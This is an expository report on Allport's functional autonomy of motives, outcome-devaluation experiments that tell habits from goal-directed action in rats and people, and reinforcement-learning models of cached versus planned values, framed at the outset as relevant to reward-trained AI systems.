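# Habits, goal-directed action and stored values: how learned behaviour outlasts its purpose, in animals and in AI systems

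## What did Allport claim, and what did he leave unexplained?

Functional autonomy is the independence of a motive from the earlier motive it grew out of. The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1897–1967) introduced the idea in 1937 to explain why people often continue an activity after their original reason for it has gone. Experimenters have since studied similar persistence in laboratory animals, and learning theorists have described several mechanisms that could produce it. The question also arises for artificial intelligence, because developers train many AI systems by reward, and these systems learn many things that are useful only as a means to that reward.

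Instrumental behaviour is behaviour that an animal or a person learned because it brings something about. In the standard laboratory case, a rat presses a lever and receives a food pellet, which is called the outcome. Reinforcement is the strengthening of behaviour by its outcome, as when the rat presses more often because pellets have followed its presses. Reinforcement explains how the rat came to press the lever, but not why it presses now. The rat may want the pellet, or the sight of the lever may be enough to make it press.

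### Allport's thesis

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued against psychologists who traced every adult interest to a short list of inborn forces, such as the instinct theorists' propensities or the psychoanalysts' sexual drive. He claimed that adult motives are "self-sustaining, contemporary systems, growing out of antecedent systems, but functionally independent of them". He compared a motive to a tree, which grows from a seed that no longer feeds it. His opponents could accept that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but they denied that a later motive could keep going without the earlier one.

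Most of Allport's evidence comes from everyday life. A man goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a wealthy banker, but he still longs for the sea, perhaps more than before. A businessman who has long been financially secure works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, for the sake of carrying on his plans.

The businessman is the better example because he is harmed by continuing to work. If he were still working for security, he would stop before the work made him lose it. Allport mentions no such harm from the sailor's longing. But both examples show at most that the first motive is gone, and another purpose may have replaced it. The businessman may work for his standing among other businessmen, or because he dreads an empty day.

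Allport built on Woodworth's earlier proposal. *Dynamic Psychology* (Woodworth, 1918) distinguished a "mechanism", which is how a person does something, from a "drive", which is what induces the person to do it. A baseball pitcher's aim and coordination are part of the mechanism, while drive explains why he plays at all and why he tries harder against one batter than another. Woodworth thought a drive was itself a mechanism, one that was already aroused and so could set off others. A hunting dog that has lost the trail keeps searching although no scent prompts it, and Woodworth inferred that an aroused tendency to catch the prey was driving the search. He thought any mechanism might act as a drive in this way. For example, a man may enter a business only for the money, then become interested in the business itself as he masters its problems. Allport summarized this view by saying that mechanisms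 may become drives.

### The animal evidence

Allport did not think a principle of human psychology needed a counterpart in animals, but he offered several. He reported that rats which will learn a certain habit only when hungry often perform it later on a full stomach, citing a 1917 study by J. D. Dodson (Allport's footnote has "Dodgson"). He also reported that rats which have learned a long, difficult path keep to it for a time even after they have learned a short, easy one, citing a 1933 study by H. C. Gilhousen. He gave each of these studies one sentence and no figures. He gave more detail about an experiment in which W. C. Olson put collodion, a solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and the rats tried to clean it off. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements, although no irritation was visible under the microscope.

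Allport concluded that old and useless habits have considerable power in their own right. The observations establish that the behaviour persists, but not what keeps it going. A rat may take the long path because the starting point triggers the familiar turns, regardless of what lies at the end, because places along the way gained value during training and kept it, or because it has come to like the path. Its route would look the same in all three cases. Gilhousen's rats also still had a goal to reach, so they may just have had a wasteful way of getting something they wanted.

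To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change something, for instance by blocking the usual route. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) describes another option, the outcome-devaluation test, in which the experimenter makes the food unappealing to the rat after training and then checks whether the rat still presses the lever.

### McDougall's objection

McDougall, the leading defender of instinct theory, thought the whole doctrine was mistaken. In *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, he considers someone who has learned to recite the alphabet or solve quadratic equations. On Woodworth's theory, that person should have gained a tendency to do these things as well as the capacity, but McDougall could find no clear instance of this. He also argued that if each of a person's countless capacities did carry its own impulse, something else would still have to explain why only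 a few of them are active at any moment. He thought capacities stay idle until some inborn impulse activates them. For example, a parent who has not used a nursery rhyme for years recites it again once there is a child to hear it. McDougall admitted that he could not prove that no capacity ever drives anyone, but he placed the burden of proof on his opponents.

Allport was answering an earlier version of the objection, from 1920. According to that version, if mechanisms become drives, then the skills people have practised most should be their strongest drives. But people ordinarily walk, speak and dress for the sake of something else, even though these are among their most practised skills.

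Allport granted that this counted against Woodworth's formula. He replied that people are driven by "the imperfect talent and the habit-in-the-making". A child who is learning to walk will walk for its own sake, and a new driver has an urge to master the car. Once the skill is complete, it becomes a tool for other purposes. The reply fitted experiments of the 1920s in which people remembered interrupted tasks better than finished ones and resumed them even against opposition. On this view, a motive is a striving for completion and subsides once that is achieved. Lifelong interests last because nobody ever completes them; a scholar, for example, always has more problems to work on.

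Allport presented this as a correction of Woodworth's book, but the book already contained most of it. Woodworth had written that a mechanism is a drive when it has become fairly effective "without having yet become entirely automatic", and that the businessman stays interested in his work as long as it does not become routine.

The reply also creates a problem that Allport does not mention. A rat that performs a learned habit on a full stomach, or keeps to an old path, is doing something well practised and probably close to automatic. If automatic habits have no driving power, as the reply holds, these rats are poor examples of autonomous motives. Later experimenters define a habit as learned behaviour that a situation triggers regardless of what its outcome is now worth. Habits in this sense are poor examples too, because they are not what Allport in 1937 called motives.

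I would not lean on the reply too hard in any case.

 

The ex-sailor presumably knew his trade when he left it. Allport could reply that seamanship is never perfected, but he could say that of any interest that lasts, and he could say that people have perfected any skill that stops driving them. Without a separate way to tell whether a skill has been perfected, this reply fits every result. The McGraw Hill textbook *Theories of Personality* rates Allport's theory low on falsifiability, the possibility that evidence could prove it wrong.

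### The revision of 1961

Allport revised his account in *Pattern and Growth in Personality* (1961). There he defined functional autonomy as an acquired system of motivation whose tensions "are not of the same kind as the antecedent tensions" from which it developed (quoted in Tarabay and Teunisse, 2020). The larger change was that he divided functional autonomy into two levels, which Connelly describes in *The Role of Self-Experience in Personality Theory* (1973). In perseverative functional autonomy, a mechanism that one motive started continues to "feed" itself, at least for a time. Allport's examples included addiction, routine and the experiments on rats. Propriate functional autonomy covers interests, sentiments and values, which influence what a person perceives, remembers and thinks about. "Propriate" comes from "proprium", Allport's word for what people regard as central to their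 lives.

Laboratory habits resemble perseverative autonomy. Yet Connelly also reports that Allport listed habits, along with reflexes and drives, among the things that are definitely not functionally autonomous. That is hard to reconcile with his use of the rat experiments, since a rat that keeps to an old path is clearly showing a habit. Perhaps he meant ordinary habits, such as tying one's shoes, that still serve some other motive.

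The revision did not supply a mechanism. Allport wrote that functional autonomy occurs because it is the core of the purposive nature of man, and that a clear understanding would have to wait for more knowledge of the nervous system. The first statement redescribes functional autonomy without explaining why one sailor goes ashore and longs for the sea while another never thinks of it again, or what happened during learning to make the difference.

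Allport also had no decisive test for whether a motive is autonomous. He conceded that it is not always possible to tell whether a motive is rooted in a drive, a childhood fixation or adult life, and he accepted that motives can be more or less autonomous. His closest approach to a criterion was that a motive is autonomous to the extent that it "seeks new goals".

### Three explanations of persistence

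With later theories of learning, we can break down the question Allport left open. Suppose the businessman is still at his desk at eight every morning, long after he stopped needing the money. There are at least three possible explanations.

1. The behaviour runs off without regard to any outcome. It is a weekday morning, and weekday mornings set off the journey to the office.
2. A stored value has survived the reward it came from. Years of profit gave the office a high estimated worth. He has kept the estimate without any record of the profits behind it, so it stays high when the profits stop mattering.
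3. The former means is now a goal. He wants the firm to do well, and he goes to the office because he expects his work there to help it.

A goal of this kind should show in his behaviour. He should keep pursuing the firm's success when money has become worthless to him, look for another way to help the firm if his usual one is blocked, and be willing to give up other things he wants for it. As a working definition based on these signs, the rest of this report calls something "intrinsically valued" if a person, animal or AI system seeks it for itself and still pursues it when it no longer serves the original end, finding new ways to do so and giving up other things for it. Allport gave no such definition, though his remark about new goals suggests a similar idea.

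The marks have to appear together. Pursuit after the original end has become worthless rules out ordinary instrumental behaviour. Finding new routes counts against habit, because a habit is a practised response to a familiar situation and can't guide an animal when that response is impossible. Persistence despite hardship or loss rules out activity that continues only because nothing better is available. Stored value is harder to rule out, since an animal may learn something new to reach a thing once paired with reward, so it also matters how long the pursuit lasts without further reward.

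By this standard Allport's cases are incomplete. The businessman gives up his health and sometimes his money, but Allport does not describe what he would do if he lost the firm and had to pursue his plans some other way. Gilhousen's rats travelled extra distance, but their original goal was still in place. The well-fed rats performed the old habit in the old way. Even behaviour that fully met the standard might still serve a new ulterior end, such as the businessman's standing among his peers. An investigator would have to test for that separately by making the suspected end worthless too.

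In his 1985 paper *Actions and Habits: The Development of Behavioural Autonomy*, the experimental psychologist Anthony Dickinson used "autonomy" to describe instrumental behaviour that no longer depends on the current value of its outcome. He concluded that the same activity can be either a habit or an action done for its result, depending on the animal's training. The shared word does not show that Dickinson drew on Allport, who applied it to motives rather than to behaviour that may have no current motive behind it. Dickinson's work took up the same question, why behaviour outlasts its purpose, in a form that experiments on rats could answer.

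## How can an experiment tell a habit from an action done for its result?

A goal-directed rat presses a lever because it wants the food and knows that pressing brings it, so in the outcome-devaluation test it should press less once the food has lost its appeal. A rat that presses out of habit should keep pressing as before, at least until it gets the food again.

### The test step by step

Adams and Dickinson published a successful test on rats in 1981, after several failures by other researchers and one by Adams himself. Perez and Dickinson (2019) describe the procedure in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar for some rats and grain for others. The other kind also arrived from time to time, whatever the rat did. The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds,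 until the rats refused it. They then gave the lever back but delivered no food. Rats that refused the pellet they had worked for pressed less than rats that refused the free one.

The free pellets made the comparison fair, because every rat had been ill and had lost its taste for one food. If illness had only left the rats weak or wary of the chamber, both groups would have slowed down equally. Taking the lever away kept the rats from connecting the nausea with pressing itself. Withholding food during the test, a procedure called extinction, mattered most. If a press had still produced a pellet, the rat would have tasted something disgusting straight after pressing, which could have weakened even a pure habit. Without pellets, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is now bad.

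Many later experimenters let the animal eat its fill of one food instead of making it ill. The logic is the same, though a full animal may lose some interest in other foods too.

A rat that keeps pressing is harder to interpret, because it may be acting from habit or the devaluation may have failed. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, reviews a 1980 experiment in which Adams checked for this. After the illness, while no sucrose pellets were being delivered, Adams's rats pressed as much as rats with no aversion. When he started delivering pellets again, they pressed less than the others. This showed that they had acquired the aversion, but it had not affected their pressing when there were no pellets to taste.

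Even a real aversion to a food sometimes fails to change what an animal does to get it. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a single session with sugar solution as the reward, some rats received a nausea-inducing injection at once and others six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In the test, the rats injected at once performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In a further experiment, the first action also declined in rats that had tasted the sugar again before the test. Balleine and Dickinson had argued that an animal may have to learn a food's new value by tasting it before that value can influence actions that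 come well before eating. A rat may therefore keep pressing a lever because it has had no chance to learn that it now dislikes the food.

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed in 1990 that an animal's behaviour should be explained by beliefs and desires only if there is evidence for both. The animal must have an instrumental belief, that the action causes the outcome, and a desire for the outcome, and the two together must produce the action. Critics replied that no single experiment can refute such an explanation. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) accepted this in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* and gave an example. Making a hungry rat thirsty changes how hard it works for sugar solution only if the rat has drunk the solution while thirsty before. An experimenter who did not know this would wrongly conclude that the rat had no desire for the solution. But they insisted that some results must count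 against such explanations, or people could credit sunflowers with beliefs and desires for turning to the light.

Devaluation changes an animal's desire for a result, but an experimenter can also test its belief about an action by changing what the action brings about. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because the signal had always been followed by food. The experimenters then arranged for each peck to cancel the food. The pecking died away, so food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. This cycle repeated. If the bird had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief. Instead, the pecking returned after those trials. It was not a habit in the sense used here either, because it depended on the signal still predicting food.

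### Overtraining and the experienced correlation

In 1982, Adams varied how much training rats received. Once the food was devalued, rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less, while those that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good. Practice alone seemed to turn an action into a habit.

The earlier failures do not fit that reading, because some of those rats had trained very little. Adams's 1980 rats had trained for only five days. Perez and Dickinson point out that the failed experiments all used an interval schedule, on which a pellet becomes available after a certain time on average and the next press collects it. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule in 1981, on which each press has the same chance of producing a pellet.

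On a ratio schedule, a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much food. If *B* is the rate of pressing and *n* is the chance that a press produces food, the rate of food is *Y* = *nB*. On an interval schedule, pressing faster soon adds little food. One common formula is *Y* = *B*/(*tB* + *a*), where *t* is the average interval and *a* depends on the animal's pattern of pressing. With an interval of one minute and *a* set to 1 for illustration, ten presses a minute produce 0.91 pellets a minute and twenty produce 0.95, so the extra ten presses add only 0.04 pellets a minute.

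Dickinson and colleagues compared the two schedules directly in 1983. They gave ratio-trained rats the same chance of food per press as interval-trained rats, and in a second comparison they matched the amount of food per minute. Both times, devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats.

In 1985 Dickinson used this difference to explain why overtraining produces habits. He argued that an animal learns that its action causes the outcome by experiencing a correlation between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. Early in training, a rat presses in bursts separated by pauses, and it gets more food when it presses more. After long training it presses at a high, steady rate. It no longer experiences periods without pressing and without food, so it experiences little correlation even on a ratio schedule. On this account, repetition matters only indirectly, by making behaviour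 uniform.

The account predicts that a rat with two things to do should stay goal-directed, because whenever it works at one it neglects the other. Kosaki and Dickinson tested this in 2010. One group of rats could press two levers, one for grain pellets and one for sugar solution. After the experimenters devalued one of the foods, these rats pressed less on the lever that had produced it, even when only that lever was present in the test. A second group had one lever that produced one of the foods, and received the other food free. These rats pressed the same amount whichever food had been devalued. All the levers were on the same interval schedule, so the schedule alone can't explain the difference between the groups.

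Young children show a similar pattern. The lecture notes *Training Effects* describe an experiment by Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) in which three- and four-year-olds performed two actions to see two video clips. Some children always had both actions available and others had one at a time, with the number of responses matched. After the children had watched one clip until they tired of it, those who had trained with both actions available preferred the action for the other clip. Those who had trained with one at a time performed both actions equally.

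Nelson found that rats trained on a single lever became insensitive to devaluation as their rate of pressing became steady. When he disrupted the routine late in training by changing the schedule or the size of the reward, rats that had trained for a long time became sensitive to devaluation again. This would be expected under Dickinson's account, but not if habits depended only on the number of repetitions.

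### What happens to the knowledge of the outcome

According to the lecture notes, Dickinson later wrote that when an animal responds steadily, its representation of what its action causes "is not maintained". However, brain experiments suggest that much of that representation survives.

In *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, Killcross and Coutureau (2003) damaged one of two neighbouring regions at the front of the brain and gave the rats either limited or extended training. The table shows whether the rats then adjusted their pressing to the current value of the food.

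| Rats | After limited training | After extended training |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | Adjusted | Did not adjust |
| Damage to the prelimbic region | Did not adjust | Did not adjust |
| Damage to the infralimbic region | Adjusted | Adjusted |

Researchers call this pattern a double dissociation, in which damage in one place removes one ability and spares another, while damage elsewhere does the reverse. The effect of a single lesion might mean only that the rats had become generally dull or that the test had become harder for them. Neither explanation fits the finding that damage a short distance away keeps rats more flexible than normal.

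The striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, shows a similar division. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine reported in 2004 that overtrained rats with damage to its outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, still pressed less for a devalued food. In 2005 Yin and colleagues found that rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, nearer the midline, ignored devaluation even after training that normally leaves behaviour goal-directed.

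Rats with permanent damage may never have formed the habit. To address this, Coutureau and Killcross, in another 2003 experiment, overtrained intact rats, devalued the food, and temporarily silenced the infralimbic cortex with a drug just before the test. The rats became sensitive to the food's value again. The drug could not have taught them that pressing the lever had produced food, so the habit must have masked this knowledge without erasing it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the knowledge lapses once behaviour becomes steady. Perhaps a steady routine only stops the rat from updating the knowledge.

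Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, found that habitual behaviour could return to goal-directed control without a drug if testing continued for long enough with no food. They suggest that practice joins separate movements into one sequence, which the animal then chooses as a whole without checking the outcome of each step. A long period without food would break the sequence up again. If they are right, some habits are parts of goal-directed behaviour whose outcomes the animal has stopped checking.

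### Experiments on people

Turning actions into habits by overtraining has been much harder in people. The best-known success is a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, in which 31 participants pressed keys in response to abstract pictures to earn two snacks. One group trained for one day and the other for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

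*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), by de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, reports five failed attempts to produce such an effect. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other, and longer practice made no reliable difference. Another experiment replaced the shocks with unpleasant noises and used up to 96 practice trials per signal. A third rewarded people with points, compared 32 repetitions with 160, and gave people only a second to respond. The last two used Tricomi's own task.

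Pool and colleagues then repeated Tricomi's experiment at several laboratories, and Gera and colleagues repeated it in a brain scanner, as Tricomi had done. Neither group found that the amount of training made a difference. Most participants changed their pressing little after either amount. Both groups concluded that the task produces habits in many people within a day, so two more days of training can add little.

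Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest instead that the devaluation had often failed. Participants knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned. They may have wanted the snack for later, or pressed because the alternative was doing nothing. To avoid this problem, the researchers used money. Their 107 participants earned pictures of gold bars and diamonds, both worth the same amount, for either one or three days. Participants then read a message announcing a crisis, which meant that gold would now cost them money.

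Longer training again made no difference to the average drop in pressing. This time 71 of the 107 participants clearly adjusted, including 40 of the 52 trained for three days and 31 of the 55 trained for one day. If longer training had built habits, a smaller share of the three-day group should have adjusted. People who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued picture as more pleasant (a correlation of 0.32), which suggests that some had misunderstood the message. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the earlier snack data and found correlations of 0.20 for Pool's participants and 0.28 for Gera's.

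Someone who keeps pressing for a snack they still want is acting for the result, but these correlations are too weak to show that every apparent habit was a failed devaluation of this kind. The researchers also predicted that all participants would fall into a single goal-directed group, but the analysis produced two. Still, their findings make it hard to argue that one day of key-pressing gives most people a habit.

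Changing the test has not revealed the overtraining effect in humans. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), by Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, used the other standard test, in which responding prevents the reward, and did not find the expected habits either. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022), repetition made responses feel more automatic to the participants but did not make the responses less sensitive to the outcome. One possible reason is that strong habits take weeks or months to form.

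Researchers have had more success when they limit people's ability to think before they act. Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, had people practise four responses to four signals over several days, then swapped two of the responses. Participants tended to give the old response when they had to answer very quickly, but the same people gave the new one when they had more time. van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, used a devaluation task and found that people made more habitual slips when they had to hold other information in mind. Hardwick's experiment changed which response was correct without making any outcome worthless, so it shows that an old link between signal and response survives. The memory experiment is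 closer to the test on rats because it used devaluation.

The failures with overtraining suggest that a few days of practice in a laboratory rarely produce a habit strong enough to persist when a person has just heard that the reward is worthless and has time to act on it. They are not evidence that people lack habits. They also affect how researchers should interpret results from people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who tend to do badly on devaluation tests. Some researchers attribute this to overactive habits, but de Wit and colleagues argue that if extra practice doesn't worsen performance on these tests, the patients' difficulty more likely lies in goal-directed control.

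### Does a persisting habit serve a new goal?

Some psychologists doubt that any behaviour happens without a goal. Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, argue that habits respond to changes in reward, but more slowly, because people pay less attention to the consequences of a routine. When a habit lasts long after it stops serving its original goal, they think it has probably become attached to a different one. Their side of the dispute is closer to Allport's view that a person who keeps up an old activity has a present motive for it.

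Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, hold that a familiar situation brings the response to mind directly, without any goal. People can still override the response, and a habit may still be useful. For example, reaching for the seatbelt out of habit makes people safer even when they aren't thinking about safety. Wood and colleagues' main objection to the view that habits depend on goals is that no result could refute it in practice, because if an experimenter shows that a habit doesn't depend on one goal, a defender can propose another.

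They illustrate the disagreement with a professor who walks to the entrance he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. Kruglanski and Szumowska would say he has a leftover goal of using that door. Wood and colleagues would say the walk across campus triggered the old route. As evidence against hidden goals, they cite experiments that tried to measure or change them. In one, hungry people who had practised choosing carrots kept choosing them over M&Ms, regardless of their unconscious attitudes to either food. In another, a method for changing people's unconscious goals about how loudly to speak had no effect on those who habitually spoke loudly in a particular setting.

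The objection that it can't be refuted applies to the general claim that there is always some goal, but not to a particular goal that an experimenter can test. In the snack experiments, for example, wanting food for later is a real reason to keep pressing when full, and removing that reason changed the results. Similarly, one could ask whether the professor would look for another way to use the old door if he found it locked. Presumably he would just walk round to the open one.

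The direct-cue account better explains the time-pressure experiments, in which the same person gives the old response when rushed and the new one with a little more time. A defender of hidden goals would have to say that the old response serves a goal that stops influencing the person within moments, on trial after trial. Hidden goals also have trouble explaining why rats immediately resumed acting on the value of the food when their infralimbic cortex was silenced. Neither finding rules out that some long-standing human routines have acquired new purposes, which laboratory tasks lasting a few days are unlikely to reveal.

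If a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it would refuse to eat, the current value of that food no longer controls its pressing, but this doesn't mean that the rat values pressing. The same is true of the fully fed rats in Allport's examples. A rat might press because a stored value for pressing has outlasted the appeal of the food, or it might merely be reacting to the lever, and its behaviour in this test would look the same either way.

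## How can a stored value outlive the reward it came from?

A stored value is a single number that estimates the long-run reward an animal can expect from an action or situation. It doesn't record what the reward was, so a rat that learns the food pellets are disgusting still has the same stored value for pressing the lever that delivered them.

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how an agent can use rewards to learn which actions to take. In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan used it to explain why rats respond to devaluation in some experiments and not in others (*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*).

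### Two ways to value an action

One proposal is that the brain has two systems for choosing actions. The first, which I will call the planner, uses model-based learning. It learns what leads to what, and when the animal has to choose, it searches through a tree of possible consequences. The second, which I will call the cache, uses model-free learning. It stores a value for each action in each situation and looks that value up when needed.

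Both systems estimate the same quantity, *Q*(*s*, *a*). This is the probability that the animal will eventually get a reward if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then makes the best choice at every later step. In a situation where the trial ends, *Q* is simply *R*(*s*), the probability that this ending brings a reward. Everywhere else,

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

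Here *s′* is a situation that might come next, and *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that the action leads there. The term "max" gives the value of the best action *a′* available in *s′*, and Σ adds up the results for every possible *s′*. Daw and colleagues also let *R* stand for how much the animal likes the food, so devaluing the food lowers *R* for the ending in which the rat eats it.

The planner has estimates of *T* and *R* and works out *Q* from them each time. The cache has neither. It corrects its stored values after each step:

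*Q* ← *Q* + α(target − *Q*)

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the value. The target is a new estimate of the value, based on the latest step. It is the reward if the step ends the trial, and otherwise the highest stored value in the situation that follows. This is plain Q-learning. Daw and colleagues used a Bayesian version, which stores a range of possible values for each action and the probability of each value.

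Suppose a rat has to press a lever, then enter the food tray and eat. After training, the stored values for pressing and entering are both 1. The food then becomes worthless, and the planner has learned this. The learning rate α is 0.5, and on each trial the cache updates the value of pressing before the value of entering.

| | Planner's value for pressing | Stored value for pressing | Stored value for entering |
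|---|---|---|---|
| Before devaluation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After devaluation, before any trial | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After trial 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After trial 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After trial 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

On the first trial, pressing leads to the tray, and the stored value for entering the tray is still 1. The target for pressing is therefore 1, and the value of pressing stays at 1. The rat then eats the worthless food, which halves the value of entering. On the second trial the target for pressing is 0.5, so its value falls to 1 + 0.5(0.5 − 1) = 0.75. The drop in value moves back one action per trial, so the action furthest from the food is the last to change.

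In an outcome-devaluation test, the rat never gets the food. In Daw and colleagues' model of the test, the stored values therefore don't change, and the cached value of pressing stays at 1. Real rats do press less when food stops coming, and a cache would also produce a slowdown if each empty tray counted as a reward of 0. But that slowdown would be the same whether or not the food had lost its appeal, and the test measures the difference between those two cases.

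### When does the cache take control?

A cache is useful even to an animal that can plan, because planning is prone to error. Searching a tree of possible actions and outcomes takes time and memory, so the brain has to approximate, and the resulting errors build up with each step of the search. The cache avoids these errors by looking up a stored value, but it learns slowly. One discovery about the food tray changes the planner's estimates for every action that leads there, while the cache needs several trials to update the values of earlier actions.

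In the model, each system tracks its uncertainty about each value, measured by the variance of its distribution over possible values. The model uses the estimate with the smaller variance. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the value, not risk. An animal that knows a lever delivers a reward exactly half the time takes a risk when it presses, but it is certain of the lever's value.

Early in training the planner's estimates are more certain, because it learns more from a few trials. After long training both systems have plenty of data, and the planner's search errors matter more. Control of lever pressing, which is two steps from the food, therefore passes to the cache, while the planner keeps control of entering the tray, which is only one step away. The planner also stays in control when a rat has two actions that earn two different foods, because the rat's experience is spread over more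 possibilities. Extra training doesn't remove this shortage of data, because the model gives old observations less weight to allow for changes in the world.

In simulations, the model lost sensitivity to devaluation after overtraining but kept it when given two actions to choose from, as rats do. The evidence for an effect of distance from the food is weaker. In the tray-entry experiment that Daw and colleagues used, the effect was significant only when the analysis combined healthy rats with two groups that had brain damage.

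Dickinson's correlation account makes the same prediction about rats with two levers. It also explains why ratio and interval schedules differ, which the 2005 model doesn't address because it treats each press as a separate choice and has no rate of pressing. The 2005 model predicts that overtraining produces habits in people, but experimenters have struggled to show this. Perhaps people make so few errors in planning two steps ahead that the cache never gains an advantage over planning in such simple tasks.

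### Do the two systems keep separate values?

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which planning and stored values lead to different choices. Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its usual pair of options 70% of the time and to the other symbol's usual pair the rest of the time. They then chose one option from that pair for a chance to win money.

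Suppose a person chooses the first symbol, reaches the pair it rarely leads to, and wins. A simple model-free learner will choose the first symbol again because that choice ended in a reward, while a planner will switch to the second symbol because it is more likely to lead back to the same pair. The participants' choices showed both tendencies. In the best-fitting model, the median weight was 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based ones.

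The researchers also scanned the participants' brains and found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds when a reward is better or worse than expected, reflected both model-free and model-based values. They had expected it to reflect only model-free values. The model-based contribution was stronger in people whose choices relied more on planning. Dopamine, the chemical messenger that many theories treat as the teaching signal for stored values, shows a similar mixture. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, letting animals eat their fill immediately reduced the dopamine released in response to a food cue. This happened before the animals had any new experience of the cue followed by unwanted food, which a purely cached value would have needed in order to change.

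These results make it doubtful that the brain keeps its stored values in a fully separate system. There are also intermediate ways to learn, such as the successor representation, which Dayan proposed in 1993. An agent using it stores how often each situation is likely to follow from the present one and multiplies this by that situation's current value. The agent adjusts at once when food loses its value, but it has to relearn when an action starts leading somewhere else.

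### Do habits store any value at all?

People in the two-step task also tended to repeat their first choice whether or not it had been rewarded. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig made this kind of repetition the basis of a theory of habits without values. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, describes a habit system that strengthens whatever action the animal often takes in a situation, regardless of the outcome. A goal-directed system first finds the rewarding action and chooses it repeatedly, and the habit system then strengthens that action because it has been repeated.

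In Miller and colleagues' simulation, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is. After 1,000 trials, the reward probabilities swap. The goal-directed system soon prefers B, but the habit system goes on favouring A until the agent has been choosing B consistently for some time. The researchers also point out that model-free and model-based values appear in largely the same brain areas, which overlap more with the circuits for goal-directed behaviour than with those for habits. They conclude that both kinds of value may belong to goal-directed control.

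If this account is right, the table above does not describe habits. The overtrained rat would be pressing because it has pressed so often before, and its habit would never have contained a stored value that could outlive the food.

Two studies from 2025 support the theory. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. They measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear part of that brain region. Dopamine rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recorded side of the brain, but it hardly responded to reward, even when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. The response to movement shrank as the mice learned which way they would go after each sound, and grew again when an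 unfamiliar noise replaced one of the sounds. This pattern fits an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted it.

The researchers then triggered dopamine release there as the mice made their choice. This did not affect the choice in progress, but over the session the mice became more likely to go to the same side. Triggering it when the outcome arrived had no such effect. Silencing neurons in this region began to disrupt performance consistently only once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

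Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, found signs of value-free learning in people. She analysed seven datasets with 594 participants, who had to learn which of three keys went with each picture. With only a few pictures to learn, participants avoided keys that had already proved wrong. With six pictures, they mostly did not, and in two datasets they came to repeat earlier errors more often than they made the other possible error.

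The best-fitting model combined working memory with a slow habit process. The habit process used an update like the one above, except that the target was 1 after every response, right or wrong. It therefore tracked only how often people had made each response. People still formed mostly good habits, because working memory led them to press the right keys often enough.

Defenders of stored values can reply that repetition alone can't find a rewarding action. In both studies, the value-free process performed at chance when the researchers simulated it alone. Greenstreet and colleagues' results also include a value signal. Dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved like a prediction error for reward, and when the mice could choose freely, triggering it at one port drew them to that port, whereas triggering dopamine in the tail of the striatum did not. Research reviewed in *VTA dopamine neuron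 activity produces spatially organized value representations* also supports the defenders, because inhibiting dopamine neurons in the midbrain can stop natural rewards from reinforcing behaviour.

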